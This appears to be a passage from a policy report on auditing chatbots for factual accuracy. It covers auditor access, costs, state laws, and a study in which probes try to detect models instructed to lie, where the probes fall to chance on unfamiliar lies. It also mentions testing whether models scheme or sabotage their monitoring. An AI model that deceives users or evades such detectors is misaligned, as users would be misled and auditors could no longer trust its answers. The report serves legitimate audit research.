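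An embedded assessor at OpenAI may measure factual errors only if the scope it agreed with the company allows it. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic sounds broader, but it may not let METR draw a random sample of users' conversations, because a company that limits which of its own staff can read users' chats will presumably limit visitors too.

The assessors' interests matter as much as their permissions. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of neural networks. Both are well suited to assessing whether a model would sabotage its own monitoring. Measuring a model's error rate on questions about prescriptions would call for different expertise, such as that of pharmacists.

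An accuracy audit would benefit greatly from the right to publish, which the experts in the New York Times case lack. An embedded assessor could probably publish an error rate, because a single percentage reveals no user's private information and very little about how the model works. The company might still call an embarrassing figure confidential, but an agreement could prevent this by stating in advance that totals and sample sizes can never be redacted.

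### How much access an accuracy audit needs

Debates about auditing usually rank access by how far into the model an auditor can see. For someone measuring accuracy, each kind of access has a different use:

| What the auditor gets | What it is good for |
|---|---|
| Answers to the auditor's own questions ("black-box" access) | Measuring errors on those questions |
| The probability the model gave each word | Finding answers that were close to a coin toss |
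| Hidden layers, the intermediate numbers between question and answer | Looking for signs of deception or uncertainty |
| Weights and training data | Rerunning the exact model and tracing where an error came from |
| Logs of production traffic | Measuring how often users get wrong answers |

Access to a chatbot's conversation logs is a different kind of access from access to its model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models and inspect every layer, but this doesn't show what people ask Meta's chatbot or how often it misleads them. An auditor with a random sample of 10,000 conversations and a reliable reference to check the answers against can estimate the error rate without seeing the weights.

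Goyal and colleagues provide some experimental support for this. They simulated three kinds of audit and varied the access to the model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own software. Each "auditor" was a small neural network, called a probe, that they trained for the task.

The researchers' first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and had the probe estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for the two groups. With a reasonably large probe, going from few queries to many reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers explain that the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

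An error rate is also an average over outputs, so the same reasoning suggests that an accuracy auditor should request more answers before requesting access to more of the model. The experiment used tiny classifiers rather than chatbots, but the statistical point doesn't depend on model size.

Access to a model's internals is more useful when the auditor doesn't trust the company. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe given only the final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50 at detecting this, however many queries it had. Adding the model's raw score and hidden layers raised the average to roughly 0.7.

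This matters for audits in which the company runs the auditor's grading instructions on its own servers and reports the results. If the company swapped in answers from a better model, they would look ordinary. Access to internals might help an auditor catch the switch, although 0.7 is far from reliable.

### Detecting a lie and detecting a mistake

The third task was lie detection in four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A machine that could detect a chatbot's false statements would make it possible to measure accuracy without references or experts.

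The researchers used an existing set of conversations in which a user asks whether a statement is true or false. Hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and otherwise gets that statement right. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instructions. The researchers used roughly 5,000 such conversations per model, with different statements for training and testing.

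The scores use the same scale as before. They give the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply:

| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to one layer helped more than having 30 times as much data. Nearly all of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. This should help auditors negotiate with companies, since a company could provide that layer and keep the rest of its model secret. But the amount of access needed varies by model. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, the only model where deeper layers kept helping.

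With full access and the most training data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. In one of the new settings, models gave a different answer from their usual one when the question involved possible harm. There the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

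Even a perfect lie detector would miss most of the errors described in this report, because the test counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model is able to produce the right one. A model that has learned the wrong year for a treaty will give that year when a user asks casually, when it is instructed to be honest and when the question comes up in a test. A probe would find no conflict between two answers, so the detector would label the reply honest, which is correct under that definition.

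This seems to be the usual situation, judging by OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, since most of the model's factual errors apparently left no sign in its reasoning.

Some mistakes can be detected from the model's output probabilities, for instance when it gives several possible years for a treaty similar probabilities. An auditor could use this to choose which answers to check first. It wouldn't help with mistakes that a model makes consistently, which may be the ones users are most likely to believe. To find those, the auditor still has to check answers against an outside source, such as a book about the treaty.

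### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence behind them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make the difference visible:

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
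| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

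They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged in January 2026 that level 3 was very difficult and level 4 not yet feasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters a lot for accuracy because level 2 auditors verify that the model they test is the one users get. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can go out of date through "configuration drift", meaning changes to the instructions, search sources or filters around a model. They also warn about audits that cover only a company's best-behaved product. A careful accuracy audit of ChatGPT's most expensive model would have the same flaw if most users get a cheaper one.

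Their proposal covers more than catastrophes. The risks include errors that harm users because a system is unreliable, and they give false medical information as one example of a harmful failure. They compared their list of risks with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and the list covered all but a few. One exception was a machine-learning book with invented citations, which they left out because it didn't cause very significant harm.

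That is reasonable for one book, but nobody would audit a product over a single invented citation, misdated treaty or wrong opening time. Yet avoiding such errors is most of what ordinary users mean by "accuracy".

Checking the 9,500 answers needed for a precise estimate of a 1% error rate would take about 1,600 hours. At $150 an hour, this would cost about $240,000, which is less than the cheapest level 1 audit in this table and about 0.05% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer under the state laws. Checking medical or legal answers separately would multiply the cost, but a company of that size could still afford it.

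### Catastrophes first

The state laws are deliberately narrow. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that all three concentrate on the most severe potential harms, and the case for this is strong. A person who gets a wrong answer can often discover and correct it, but nobody can reverse an epidemic. Few people can judge whether a model would help to make a weapon, and having them check answers to history questions would waste their expertise.

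Laws are most necessary where the market gives companies the least reason to be careful. Companies have more reason to fix ordinary errors voluntarily than to help prevent a biological attack. Customers will leave a chatbot that keeps misleading them, but the victims of an attack may never have used the product, and their losses could exceed what the company can pay.

Even rare errors can injure many people when a chatbot is widely used. Suppose a billion people each ask a chatbot one medical question a year, and one answer in 100,000 leads to a serious injury. That would be 10,000 injuries a year, and developers wouldn't have to report any of them. An attack that injures 10 million people, with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, has the same expected number of injuries per year.

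These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But an auditor with a sample of conversations could measure how often medical answers are dangerously wrong, which is a large part of the first estimate. The auditor could not work out the probability of an unprecedented attack from any sample. For lawmakers checking whether their priorities are right, accuracy is therefore easier to investigate.

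Customer pressure is also a weaker incentive for accuracy than it seems, because customers punish only the errors they notice. A company that halved its unnoticed errors would have trouble proving it. Without a published error rate, a developer may gain more from making its chatbot sound confident than from making it accurate.

The two goals also require mostly different experts. Weapons assessments need biologists and security specialists, while an accuracy audit needs nurses, librarians and lawyers, who are far more numerous. A sample of 9,500 answers would take up little of the company's limited time or the public's limited attention.

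A better objection is that government shouldn't decide what is true. The federal purchasing order lists accuracy alongside ideological neutrality, and an official who dislikes a chatbot's answers about immigration or climate could easily call them inaccurate. This is a good reason not to let a state decide which answers are correct or fine companies for individual false statements. The objection is much weaker if the law requires only that accuracy be measured and the auditor sticks to questions with a clear reference, such as whether a court case exists or whether a cited page supports the claim.

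States could require developers to include in their existing transparency reports the error rate in a random sample of recent answers, along with the sample size, the definition of an error and the results of human checks on any automated grader. In Illinois, the yearly auditor would then have to check whether the developer had published this information. States would also need to extend the ban on misleading statements to the error rate, because the ban now covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the framework.
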